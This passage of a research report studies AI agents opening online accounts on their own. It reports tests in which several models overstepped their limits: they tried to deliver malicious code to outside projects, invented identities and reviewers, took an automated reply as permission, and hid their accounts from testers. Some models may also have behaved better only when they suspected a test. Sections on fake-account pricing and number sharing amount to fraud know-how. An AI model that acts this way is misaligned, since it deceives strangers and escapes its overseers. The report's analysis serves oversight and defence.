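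These are the October results for all eight models:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
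| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because it considered the attack wrong or outside its task, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it did not expect the attack to work. A more skilled GPT-5.5 with the same inclinations might well stop scoring zero.

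Agents often got stuck trying to get an account. In one run, Mythos 5 tried to create a GitHub account but abandoned its plan after failing to get a working email route and failing a CAPTCHA. Runs with GPT-6 Astra also often ended at this stage. However, the obstacles were simulated, and at least one was faulty: GPT-6 Astra correctly identified a bug in a CAPTCHA. The test is therefore better evidence of how often models try to get an account than of how often they would succeed.

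Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of its 200 runs and tried to deliver malicious code in about 16. If all of those attempts came from runs with a fake identity, roughly three in ten fake identities led to an attempted attack. The true proportion may be higher, because 153 of the 200 runs ended early when the model ran out of room for more text.

### GPT-6 Astra asks for permission

AISI had first used these scenarios to test GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, September 2026) reported that Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The October figures are slightly higher but follow the same pattern.

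GPT-6 Astra also worked on its reputation. In some runs it submitted harmless contributions before the malicious one, as Jia Tan did over a much longer period, and in some it tried again under new identities. In one excerpt from its reasoning, after others had seen through its account, it notes that its reputation is now bad and considers a new identity with a clean email address.

Unlike the two older OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra often asked before acting. In the ten scenarios that had most often led it to misbehave in early tests, it asked the operator for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. The same automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this as approval in 44% of the runs, sometimes even after noting that the message was probably automated.

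An automatic reply can't turn an identity the agent acquired into one it was granted, because whoever wrote the reply did not know what the agent would ask. Such replies are standard in tests of unattended agents, so a developer can easily appear to approve accounts that no person has considered. It is still valuable for agents to ask, because a person reading the questions could have stopped many of these attacks by refusing.

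Clearer instructions helped here too. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra acted against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs (52%) under the standard instructions. When the researchers added one line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, this fell to 4 of 49 (about 8%). At that rate, a developer running 100 such tasks would still expect about eight attacks.

OpenAI, by contrast, found the model less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The two findings could both be true, since OpenAI's covers a range of alignment tests and AISI's covers one kind of hacking exercise with the filters off. GPT-6 Astra also usually recognised that its surroundings were artificial. In the October comparison, it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had thought the maintainers were real,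 although Mythos 5's record shows that a model's claim to be in a simulation does little to excuse its actions.

### Whether newer models improved or noticed the test

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in the 100 scenarios. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, but AISI says the models may instead have recognised that their alignment was being tested and behaved accordingly. The newer models raised the possibility that they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs.

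A model's suspicion that it is being tested could greatly change its measured attack rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model attacks in 30% of runs when it suspects nothing and never attacks when it suspects an alignment test. If it is suspicious in 2% of runs, it attacks in 29.4% of all runs. If a later version is suspicious in 90% of runs, it attacks in 3%, a roughly tenfold drop even though it behaves no better when it suspects nothing.

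Anthropic has some evidence of a real improvement. Its September assessment reported that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But biased reasoning is only one cause of the behaviour, and the experiment does not show how much of the drop in attacks came from training. Both explanations are probably partly right.

The same models also behaved very differently across tests. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, whereas in AISI's scenarios they tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs. One possible reason is that Anthropic's exercise could not be solved within the rules, so the models had to either break them or fail. Neither figure reliably indicates how often these models would open unauthorised accounts in ordinary work.

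### Capability, propensity and durability

The two incidents show that Mythos 5 can open accounts on real services without a person's help, and has done so on at least two well-known sites. They provide little evidence about whether the five models that took no unsanctioned action in AISI's exercise could do the same, because nobody asked those models to open accounts and they may never have tried.

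For *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker interviewed two researchers who interpret the evidence on propensity differently. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks the agents did what people asked: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately give agents the means to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks it matters that similar behaviour has appeared at several companies, all of which have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

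Mitchell's point limits how far the results apply. All of them come from hacking exercises with the filters off, and AISI had found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But an order to hack a simulated network is not an order to invent a reviewer and mislead a stranger, so Hobbhahn is right to treat the choice of method as a problem in itself. The agents chose it to finish their exercises. Investigators did not report an agent in either incident opening an account to keep itself running or to escape its principal's control.

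There is much less evidence on how long such identities can last. The activity in AISI's exercise spanned only about three days. At the 5.5% weekly loss rate estimated from the Zurich experiment, an account would have a 98% chance of surviving that long, so surviving three days is weak evidence of durability. AISI and GitHub also cut the episode short, so nobody knows how much longer the accounts would have lasted.

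## Identity checks and what they cost an agent

Mythos 5 got its mailbox without a phone number because not all mail providers require one. How much a check hinders an agent depends on what the check requires, how hard that is to provide, and whether a rival service requires less.

### From a working address to a liable person

These are the usual checks, from weakest to strongest. Errors include turning away honest people as well as letting in the wrong ones.

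| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Who pays for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email confirmation | A working address | Who reads the mail, and how many other addresses they have | Whoever gets spam or abuse from the account |
| CAPTCHA | The ability to solve a puzzle, once a fair sign of a human | Who the human is | People with poor sight or hearing |
| Phone verification | Access to a number, a slightly scarce resource | Who owns the number, and how many accounts it serves | People without a number of their own |
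| Payment card | A means of payment, usually from a bank that identified its customer | Whether the payer is the cardholder | The cardholder, bank or shop if the card is stolen |
| Document with selfie | A legal person whom a court can hold liable | Who uses the account afterwards | People whose identity a fraudster has borrowed, and honest applicants whom the software rejects |
| Business verification | A registered company and sometimes its owners | Whether the company does any real business | Small firms, which have to gather the papers and wait |

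Only the last two checks identify anybody. A phone number doesn't, even though most people have only one or two, because disposable numbers can also receive verification codes. *Your Code is 0000* (2023), a study of these numbers, found that global services such as Google and Facebook, along with banks and governments, sent codes to them. It also found that the messages they received for creating fake accounts had grown from thousands a year in 2018 to millions.

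Every model in AISI's 2025 tests failed a simple version of a document check with a selfie. Such a check has to establish both that the document is genuine and that its owner is in front of the camera. Ruslan Rashitkhanov, a legal scholar at Kutafin University in Moscow, treats these as separate problems in Moskva News Agency's *ИИ-агенты могут регистрировать аккаунты на людей без их согласия* ("AI agents can register accounts in people's names without their consent"). He argues that an agent can fill in a form and upload a photograph, but that showing a living person is present is a different problem. He knew of too little public data to conclude that anyone was passing Russian services' biometric checks in bulk without human help.

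Identification errors can harm people who never used the service. The same article describes Amanda Smith, an American who discovered that a stranger had opened an account in her name with a payment service and used it to cheat a buyer out of $1,000. Smith could not log in to the account, but the payment service gave her details to the police, who arrested her, and she faces up to six years in prison.

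### Where the law requires identification

The strictest identity rules apply to financial services. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects countries to make banks identify their customers and verify the details against reliable documents or data. Most countries have written these standards into national law. US banks must run customer identification programmes. In June 2026 five US agencies proposed the same requirement for companies that issue payment stablecoins, cryptocurrency tokens tied to the value of ordinary money, according to RegAlert's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026). The proposal covers people who hold accounts with the issuer, which may not include someone who receives tokens from another user.

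Rules on phone numbers vary more. Many countries require identification from anyone who buys a SIM card, the chip that ties a phone to its number. The United States has no such general rule, but PolicyRisk's *FCC Wants Phone Companies to Verify Every Customer* describes a proposal by the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, that phone companies verify every customer against records such as a copy of an identity document.

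The main law for domain names is Article 28 of NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive. It requires registries (which run endings such as .de) and companies that sell domains to keep accurate and complete data on holders and to have verification procedures, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. A directive takes effect through national laws. Moynihan found in *Trends in the Transposition Journey of Art 28 of NIS2* that only Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania met the October 2024 deadline. Germany's law took effect on 6 December 2025, according to CircleID's *NIS2*, and Austria's on 1 October 2026.

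Article 28 does not oblige every domain holder to show a passport. The DNS Research Federation's *NIS2 Cooperation Group guidance* explains that the EU guidance on verifying holders is not binding, though its drafters meant it as a minimum. The German registry runs an automated risk assessment on every registration and every change of owner, according to IP Twins' *NIS2 for Domain Name Managers* (2026). In Austria, new holders must now supply a phone number, but they have to prove their details only if the registry or the seller finds a discrepancy. According to nic.at's *NIS2 and NISG2026*, if the holder has proved nothing after 21 days, the registry disables the domain, along with any website and email addresses on it. The holder then has 30 more days before losing the domain altogether. An agent with invented details could keep an Austrian domain for years if nobody noticed a discrepancy,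 but once somebody did, it would have about three weeks before the domain stopped working.

US law does not yet require companies that rent out computers to identify their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed such a rule in January 2024, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. Providers would collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and internet address. They would also have to verify the identity of foreign customers and of anyone who owned at least 25% of a foreign customer or had substantial control over it, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. The comment period closed in April 2024, but the rule was still not final in 2026, according to *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* by VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks.

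A different US rule did take effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It applies only above the equivalent of several hundred top AI chips, so it would not affect an agent that rents one cheap server. Some hosting companies identify customers anyway. The German company Hetzner has hired a verification firm to run KYC checks on new customers, according to Webhosting.today's *NIS2 is reshaping hosting whether you are ready or not* (2026).

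Most countries have no general law requiring email, social media or code hosting providers to identify their users, although China requires real names and some countries now require proof of age. The mailbox, PyPI account and GitHub accounts that Mythos 5 opened in the two incidents were all on services of this kind.

### The price of a text message

Phone checks are the only identity checks with a good public price record. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what suppliers charge for text-message verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. Each price is for a phone number that can receive one code. In the year to July 2025, the price averaged $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University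 of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo identification rules. Identification rules alone can't account for high prices, since Russia also requires a passport for a SIM card and was the cheapest of the five countries. Russia later banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 suppliers had stopped offering Russian registrations. Suppliers based in Russia still sold registrations from other countries.

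Prices also differ by platform. A verification cost about $0.10 on average for X or Instagram, but $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram. The two messaging apps show a user's phone number to others, so a buyer who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. In the 30 days before a national election, prices rose an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, which suggests political operators were buying.

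The cheapest offer is not always the best value, because success rates vary widely between suppliers. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large supplier's codes worked 21% of the time and another's worked over 90% of the time. Much of the difference came from the use of physical SIM cards, whose numbers are harder for platforms to distinguish from an ordinary customer's than numbers that exist only in software.

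In October 2025, police arrested seven people, mostly in Latvia, over a service that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. Criminals used the numbers to set up close to 50 million fake accounts, according to Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025). Officers seized 40,000 SIM cards and 1,200 devices that hold banks of them. That is about 1,250 accounts per seized card, though the group had presumably used up many earlier cards. Frauds linked to the service had more than 3,000 victims in Austria and Latvia, and CyberScoop put the losses there at about $5.8 million.

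### What 100 accounts would cost

Suppose an agent wants 100 accounts on each of three services. The first two ask for one phone code per account. The first has a weak check that accepts American numbers, while the second has a stronger one that accepts only Japanese numbers. The third service demands a document and a selfie. No comparable index covers document checks, so the last row assumes an invented price of $50 per account, which the agent pays to a willing person.

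| Check | Price per account | 100 accounts, opened once | A year, if bans force the agent to replace all 100 every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text code, US number | $0.26 | $26 | $312 |
| Text code, Japanese number | $4.93 | $493 | $5,916 |
| Document with selfie | $50 (invented) | $5,000 | $60,000 |

The totals leave out the cost of computing and failed attempts. If a supplier charged for failures and only 21% of codes worked, the $26 would rise to $124. The assumption that an agent replaces everything monthly is also pessimistic. At the 5.5% weekly loss rate estimated from the Zurich experiment, an agent that maintained 100 accounts would open about 390 in a year instead of 1,200, and pay about a third as much.

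Bans multiply the total cost by the same factor for every check, so they add much more when each account is expensive. Replacing 100 banned accounts every month adds $286 a year with the weak phone check, a small sum for most fraudsters, and $55,000 with the document check. If the service allows only one account per person, the document check also requires 100 willing people for 100 accounts, and 1,200 over a year of monthly replacement. An agent with enough money can keep buying phone codes, but it may run out of willing people, and any of them could go to the police.

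The price of a phone number hardly matters to an agent that nobody funds. Mythos 5 had no way to pay for one, whether it cost ten cents or five dollars. Phone checks therefore distinguish agents by whether they have money, so they do little to stop a fraudster's agents and rather more to stop an agent acting without its principal.

### When several accounts share one phone number

The example assumes that each account needs its own code from its own number. Often it doesn't, as Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) show in *Identity Amortization*. Suppose a phone number costs *K*, every account costs a further *c* for things that it can't share, and the service lets one number verify up to *m* accounts. With a separate number for each, *g* accounts cost

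*g* × (*K* + *c*).

With shared numbers they cost

*K* × ⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *g* × *c*,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of phone numbers. If a number costs $5, the other costs are $1 and five accounts can share a number, then 100 accounts cost $200 instead of $600. Using published phone-verification prices, Maleki and colleagues found that estimates made per account overstate an attacker's costs by a factor of between 1.6 and 4.3. Sharing is common in practice. They cite an earlier study of Google accounts in which numbers that served five or more accounts were behind 58% of the abusive ones.

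A service can make fake accounts more expensive by limiting each phone number to one account. In the example, this raises the attacker's cost from $2 to $6 per account and adds nothing to an honest user's bill, except in households where several people share a phone. Raising the price of what the service asks for works less well. Doubling the price of a number to $10 costs an honest user with one account another $5, but costs the attacker only $1 more per account.

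Loosening a limit makes an attack cheaper. In 2023 Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides its users' locations, raised the number of relay servers allowed per internet address from two to eight. According to the model, this made it 8% to 72% cheaper to take over a quarter of the servers that direct users to hidden sites, depending on how much an address costs compared with a server.

Sharing a number does leave the agent open to the linked bans described earlier.

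### What attracts malicious domain registrations

Price and convenience matter for domains too. Interisle Consulting Group's *Submission of Interisle research report* (2026) found that security providers had already blocklisted 10% of the domains registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com. To find out where such domains come from, ICANN funded a study of phishing, which uses fake websites to trick people into giving up their passwords. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared about 14,500 domains that phishers had registered with 15,400 harmless ones. The phishers' domains cost $4.71 on average and the harmless ones $8.62, according to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025).

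Checks at the point of sale were light. Of 31 sellers, 26 sent a confirmation email, but only six made sure that a phone number worked. Nosyk and colleagues then estimated how the number of phishing domains varied with each seller's practices, holding the others constant:

| Practice | Phishing domains |
|---|---|
| Lets software open accounts or register domains | 401% more |
| Each dollar of discount | 49% more |
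| Accepts cryptocurrency | 30% more |
| Restricts who may register, for example by checking identity | 63% fewer |
| Verifies an email address or phone number before the sale | 70% fewer |
| Accepts bank transfers | 74% fewer |

The first row matters most for agents, because an interface built for software lets them skip the web form. But these are correlations, and other differences between sellers probably explain some of the results. One reason for caution is that sellers that gave away website security certificates had 81% fewer phishing domains, although Nosyk and colleagues had expected free certificates to attract phishers.

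In a second analysis, restrictions cut the odds of an individual domain being malicious by only about 19%. If they had driven away only phishers, the odds should have fallen by about as much as the number of phishing domains did, so sellers with restrictions probably have fewer honest customers too. ICANN, however, says the measures did not appear to deter legitimate buyers.

How well identity checks prevent abuse depends heavily on how a country carries them out. Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require identification, but .dk has little abuse while .cn remains among the most abused domain endings. When China first tightened its rules and raised the minimum price from about 15 cents to $10, spammers moved to other endings, according to earlier research that Nosyk and colleagues cite.

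The study also found that sellers' speed in taking down phishing sites made almost no difference to where phishers registered. The sites lasted about an hour on average after a security company listed them, which can be long enough to collect passwords. An hour is useless to an agent that needs to keep an identity for months, so fast takedowns may do more against persistent identities than against phishing.

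### Accounts that change hands

Every check in the table takes place when someone opens an account. If a different person or an agent later takes over the account, the service has verified someone who no longer uses it.

Some people open accounts to sell them. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client on a site for small online jobs who bought 2,290 YouTube accounts for $251.90, or 11 cents each. Real people had created them, so software that looks for one person opening many accounts would have found nothing. The client refused to pay for any account that YouTube asked to verify by phone, which suggests that even this weak check would have been an obstacle.

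Established accounts cost far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 accounts advertised for sale. The median asking price was $298 for Instagram and $755 for TikTok, and 30% of the accounts dated from before 2020. At that median, 100 Instagram accounts would cost $29,800, about 3,000 times as much as 100 text codes at ten cents each. Buyers pay for age, history and followers, which a new account lacks even if the service checked its owner carefully. A stolen account has the same advantages, and neither a buyer nor a thief has to pass a sign-up check.

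A service can still notice that an account has changed. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) gives the example of an account that spends six years on a quiet hobby and then six weeks on coordinated political messages. The sudden change looks suspicious despite the account's age. This idea is plausible, but the study did not test it. Services can also repeat a check at risky moments. Rashitkhanov says that they already monitor where requests come from and how a device behaves, and ask for confirmation when something looks suspicious. The German registry does this for domains by making an assessment after each change of owner, but a seller who hands over the password does not trigger one.

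### Exclusion, privacy and anonymity

Stronger checks shut out some honest people. Danish holders of a .dk domain prove their identity with a national electronic ID, while foreigners must use other methods. When the Dutch registry wrote *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off*, few if any electronic ID systems could check applicants from outside Europe. People with no identity documents are even worse off. One option is to check documents only when a case looks suspicious, as Austria does. Most applicants then avoid the check, but so does an agent whose invented details look ordinary.

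Identity records also create a risk, because a thief who copies them can impersonate everyone in them. Croatia requires domain companies to keep holders' data for 25 years after the right to use a domain ends, according to Moynihan. A service could reduce the risk by having a specialist firm check identity documents and report only the result, though thieves would then target that firm's records. Cryptographic credentials that prove someone is a person without revealing their identity may eventually work better.

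The loss of anonymity is the hardest to remedy, since a dissident or whistleblower may be in danger if anyone can connect them to a website. Webhosting.today reports that in March 2026 the German company IONOS stopped letting domain holders hide their details from public directories and made business customers' details visible to everyone. Supporters of identification reply that a registry can know who a holder is without publishing it. Austria's registry publishes the contact details of companies but not of private individuals, and Article 28 lets police and others with a legitimate reason request personal data, with an answer due within 72 hours. Keeping details unpublished protects bloggers from strangers but not from their own government. A blogger whose government is the threat may be better off with a service that asks only for an email address, even though an agent can use it too.

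## Accounts and identifiers meant for agents

Most sign-up checks rest on the assumption that a program has no good reason to open an account. In 2026 several companies began inviting agents to sign up, usually on condition that a person approves. An account opened by an agent is now weaker evidence of trouble than it used to be, because the agent may well have had permission.

### Services that let agents sign up

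Cloudflare, a company that hosts websites and sells domains, now lets an agent open an account, start a paid subscription, buy a domain and put a website on it in one session. Cloudflare (2026) announced the scheme on 30 April with the payment company Stripe. The user first logs in to Stripe, which vouches for them to Cloudflare. Cloudflare then opens an account automatically, unless the user's email address already has one, in which case the user must grant access to it. The user must also accept Cloudflare's terms and give Stripe a means of payment. The agent never sees the card number, and by default it can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. Stripe has also brought in other companies, including the hosting company Vercel.

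This removes the obstacle that stopped Mythos 5 from getting a phone number, but only for an agent whose principal is willing to pay.

Stripe's assurance about a user is only as reliable as its knowledge of that user. Cloudflare mentions a login and a payment method but no identity document, and any platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's place in the scheme. Domains are also some cause for concern, because the INFERMAL study found far more phishing at sellers that let software register domains. A spending cap and a known payer may well reduce that problem, but nobody has published figures for the new scheme.

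AgentMail sells mailboxes for agents, and an agent can sign itself up. According to AgentMail's *Agent Onboarding*, what the agent may do depends on how far a person has become involved:

- If the agent gives no person's email address, it gets one inbox that can receive mail but not send any.
- If it gives an address that nobody has confirmed, it can send 10 emails a day, all of them to that address.
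- Once the person passes on a six-digit code or claims the inbox, the agent can have three inboxes and send 100 emails a day. At first it can write to only three different recipients in an hour and ten in a week.

In *agent.email*, a post on the company's blog, Kim argues that letting agents register themselves carries no risk, because they can do nothing harmful until a person authorises them. The limits should prevent spam, but many sites require a new user only to receive a confirmation message. The company itself suggests using a new inbox to sign up for services, and Nylas advertises its similar mailboxes for this purpose. The six-digit code also proves no more than any other email confirmation.

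Kim describes a user who had never heard of AgentMail until their agent discovered it and preferred it to the user's own identity. An inbox opened this way is an acquired identity until the user approves it, and a granted one afterwards. An alarm for any account an agent opens without being asked would go off here too, even though the agent's first email is supposed to tell the user about the inbox. Mythos 5, by contrast, never told its testers about its accounts. Whether an agent promptly reports a new account may therefore be more informative about the agent than whether anyone requested it.

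Authorised accounts are also becoming very common. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) notes that Moltbook, a social site restricted to AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. In the earlier example, 3% of ordinary runs opened an account on request, and about 1% of alerts were correct when the monitor couldn't tell granted accounts from acquired ones. If 30% of ordinary runs opened an account, about 0.1% of alerts would be correct.

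### A name is not proof of identity

Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on the OpenClaw framework and let twenty AI researchers interact with them for two weeks. Each agent had its own email account, its own machine and access to the chat service Discord. Each also had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. Some of the researchers tried to break the agents, including by impersonating people.

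The agents sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners, and the study lists identity spoofing, or posing as someone else, among the weaknesses it found. People can choose their own display names in a chat, so an agent that identifies its owner by name alone gives an impostor the owner's powers. These agents could rewrite their own memory and instructions when asked. The study was exploratory, so it shows that such attacks can work but not how often. The agents resisted some attempts at manipulation, and one refused to help with email spoofing.

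People have the same problem when an agent writes to them. The maintainer who heard from Mythos 5's invented reviewer and the one who got an email from Kai Gritun each had a name and some account history, but neither of these identified anyone responsible for the message. Giving an agent its own mailbox doesn't help, because the agent can use it under any name.

The accounts in the Discord study were identities granted to the agents, which needed a lot of human help to open them. But occasionally an agent completed a complicated job alone. Shapira and colleagues describe one that set up a complete email service over several hours, comparing providers and correcting wrong assumptions.

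### Four ways to prove who or what is there

Researchers and engineers have proposed several kinds of proof that are harder to copy than a name. They differ in what they prove:

| Proof | Who issues it | What it proves | What else it reveals | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The company that runs the agent | Which running copy of which AI system is acting | Documentation, past incidents, related agents | Services block it, or the company shuts the agent down |
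| Delegation token | The user | That this user authorised this agent, within stated limits | The user's account | It expires, or the user revokes it |
| Signed web request | The bot's operator | That the holder of a particular key sent the request | Whatever the operator publishes about itself | The operator withdraws the key, or sites block it |
| Personhood credential | A government or other trusted body | That the holder is a person | Whether the holder has already used it on this site | It expires, or a site bars its holder |

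*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares agent identifiers to aircraft tail numbers, which can be used to look up an aircraft's maintenance history. Each identifier refers to one running copy of a system, roughly one chat session. The issuer signs it cryptographically so that nobody can alter it or forge another in the issuer's name. The issuer also ties it to the agent's output so that nobody can use it for a different agent.

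One of their examples is an agent that creates helpers at several AI companies to make scam phone calls. Each helper's identifier names the agent that created it, so the police can trace one call back to the original agent and its user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an existing record such as an internet address can help investigators but may not single out one agent. If a service blocks an agent's access key, the agent can still operate on other services.

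The scheme's main gap is that people who run open models on their own machines have no company to issue the identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service for such users, but joining it would be voluntary. The influence campaigns described earlier reportedly ran on open models.

**Delegation tokens.** *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a user logs in to an identity provider such as Google and registers the agent there. The user then signs a token that refers to both the user and the agent and states what the agent may do and until when. A website checks the token before letting the agent in. The design extends OAuth, the system that lets people give a calendar app access to their airline bookings without sharing a password.

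A website that asked for a token of this kind would have learned that nobody had authorised Mythos 5's accounts. Such tokens would also help settle who is liable. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for acts that an outsider reasonably believed it had authorised, and a website that can check a token has less need to infer authority from appearances.

This approach has several weaknesses. The identity provider can see which services the agent visits. If the agent asks for approval too often, people stop reading the requests and click yes. The automatic replies that GPT-6 Astra took for permission are an extreme case of this. The user's identity may rest only on an email account, in which case the agent's authority can be traced only to a mailbox. According to *AI Identity* (2026), if an agent passes work to another agent, which passes it to a third,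 no standard ready for general use lets every website along the way trace the authority back to a person.

**Signed web requests.** Bots commonly send websites their name, but any program can send the same name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a way to prevent this. The operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key. A related draft from the IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet, lists what operators can publish about themselves, including their purpose and how many requests to expect (*Registry and Signature Agent card*, 2026). The signing method was also an IETF draft as of September 2026.

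A signature proves that the same operator has come back, but not who that operator is. Anyone can create a new key for free, so signatures don't solve the problem of cheap pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick described.

**Personhood credentials** identify people instead of agents, and are close to the once-only pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick considered. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer give each person at most one credential, after a check that depends at some point on the physical world, such as an in-person visit or a passport. The holder then proves to websites that they have a credential by using a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each website sees a different pseudonym, and websites and issuers can't connect a person's pseudonyms even if they pool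 their records.

Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that none can control who gets to use the internet. Each person could then have a limited number of credentials. With three issuers and one account per credential on a site, somebody who wants 100 accounts there needs credentials from at least 34 people. If a site bans an account, its holder can't return with the same credential.

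People could still sell or lend their credentials, or verify an account and hand it to an agent. Regular expiry and a small number of credentials per person both limit this. Adler and colleagues also assumed in 2024 that AI could not break modern cryptography, which becomes less safe to assume as models improve at mathematics.

### NIST starts with agents inside companies

The US standards institute, NIST, is also working on agent identity. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST asks how to identify an agent, withdraw its credentials and tie its actions to a person's authorisation. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

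The project covers agents that organisations run on their own systems. It leaves "external agents from untrusted sources" for possible later work. For a website, an agent that signs up with an acquired identity falls into that category. Starting with companies is sensible, since a company can give each of its agents a separate login and keep a list of them. But the hardest cases come later, and progress is slow. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE's web page for the project (SI stands for "super intelligence"), still lists a draft project description as forthcoming.

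Drawing on the comments, NIST's *Back to the Future* also reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords, which may make it hard for a website to tell the agent from its user. Identifiers and tokens don't help if people find it easier to share a password.

### Does it help if only honest agents declare themselves?

An agent that has acquired an identity can ignore all these schemes and sign up as a person. Suppose that 100,000 people and 1,000 agents join a site in a week, and that ten of the agents are unauthorised. If no agent declares itself, about one new account in 10,000 is unauthorised. If 90% of the authorised agents declare themselves, 100,109 undeclared accounts remain, and still only about one in 10,000 of them is unauthorised, so the declarations barely help the site find the unauthorised agents.

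If the site can recognise undeclared agents, however, it has only 109 accounts to look into, and ten of them, or 9%, are unauthorised. If 99% of authorised agents declare themselves, about half of the accounts left to look into are unauthorised. Declarations therefore help to find acquired identities only when undeclared agents are easy to recognise, and they become harder to recognise as models improve. A company monitoring its own agents has an easier task, because it knows that all their traffic comes from agents.

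The alternative is to make undeclared accounts less useful. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could limit how fast an agent without an identifier can work, or ask visitors who fail a CAPTCHA to show one. They take as their model HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, which became normal after browsers began to warn people about sites without it. But a person who fails a CAPTCHA looks like an undeclared agent, so such rules would also slow down some people with poor sight. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and would still let agents without identifiers use services.

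At present, operators often have an incentive to hide that an account belongs to an agent. GitHub and PyPI require a human to create an account, so an agent that discloses that it signed up on its own is admitting that it broke the rules. Operators will have little reason to declare their agents until doing so brings benefits such as higher limits or a way past CAPTCHAs.

Still, declared identities are useful even when undeclared agents go undetected. Many agents that cause trouble will belong to people who would stop them if they knew. If an agent with an identifier spams several forums, the forums can all report it to the same company, which can shut it down. An identifier might also have given Shambaugh someone to contact straight away about MJ Rathbun, but that agent's operator wanted to stay anonymous and used models from several companies, so might not have attached one.

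It also matters whether the agent or its network attaches the proof. Mythos 5 probably wouldn't have volunteered an identifier while posing as an independent reviewer. If AISI's network had signed every request that left the test machines, GitHub could have seen where both of the agent's accounts came from, whatever names they used. That only works while the agent stays on a network that somebody responsible controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered it too early to say whether agent identity schemes would work at scale, and listed resistance to tampering and circumvention among the unsolved problems.

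## Whether to make it a dangerous-capability threshold

Websites can't yet reliably recognise an agent that signs up as a person, so much depends on the companies that develop the models. Several have published policies that tie safeguards to particular abilities. A developer could add acquiring and keeping online accounts to those abilities, which would commit it to act once a model could do this. It could also watch for such accounts without committing to act, or restrict what its agents can access.

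### What a threshold needs

A threshold is the "if" in an if-then commitment, and crossing it obliges the developer to add safeguards or stop. The ability to acquire online identities justifies a threshold only if it has a credible path to severe harm, tests can measure its level, the developer would have enough warning to prepare, and there is a response that would reduce the harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out similar criteria for deciding which abilities the company tracks most closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable and severe, where "severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The outcome must also be impossible to achieve with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

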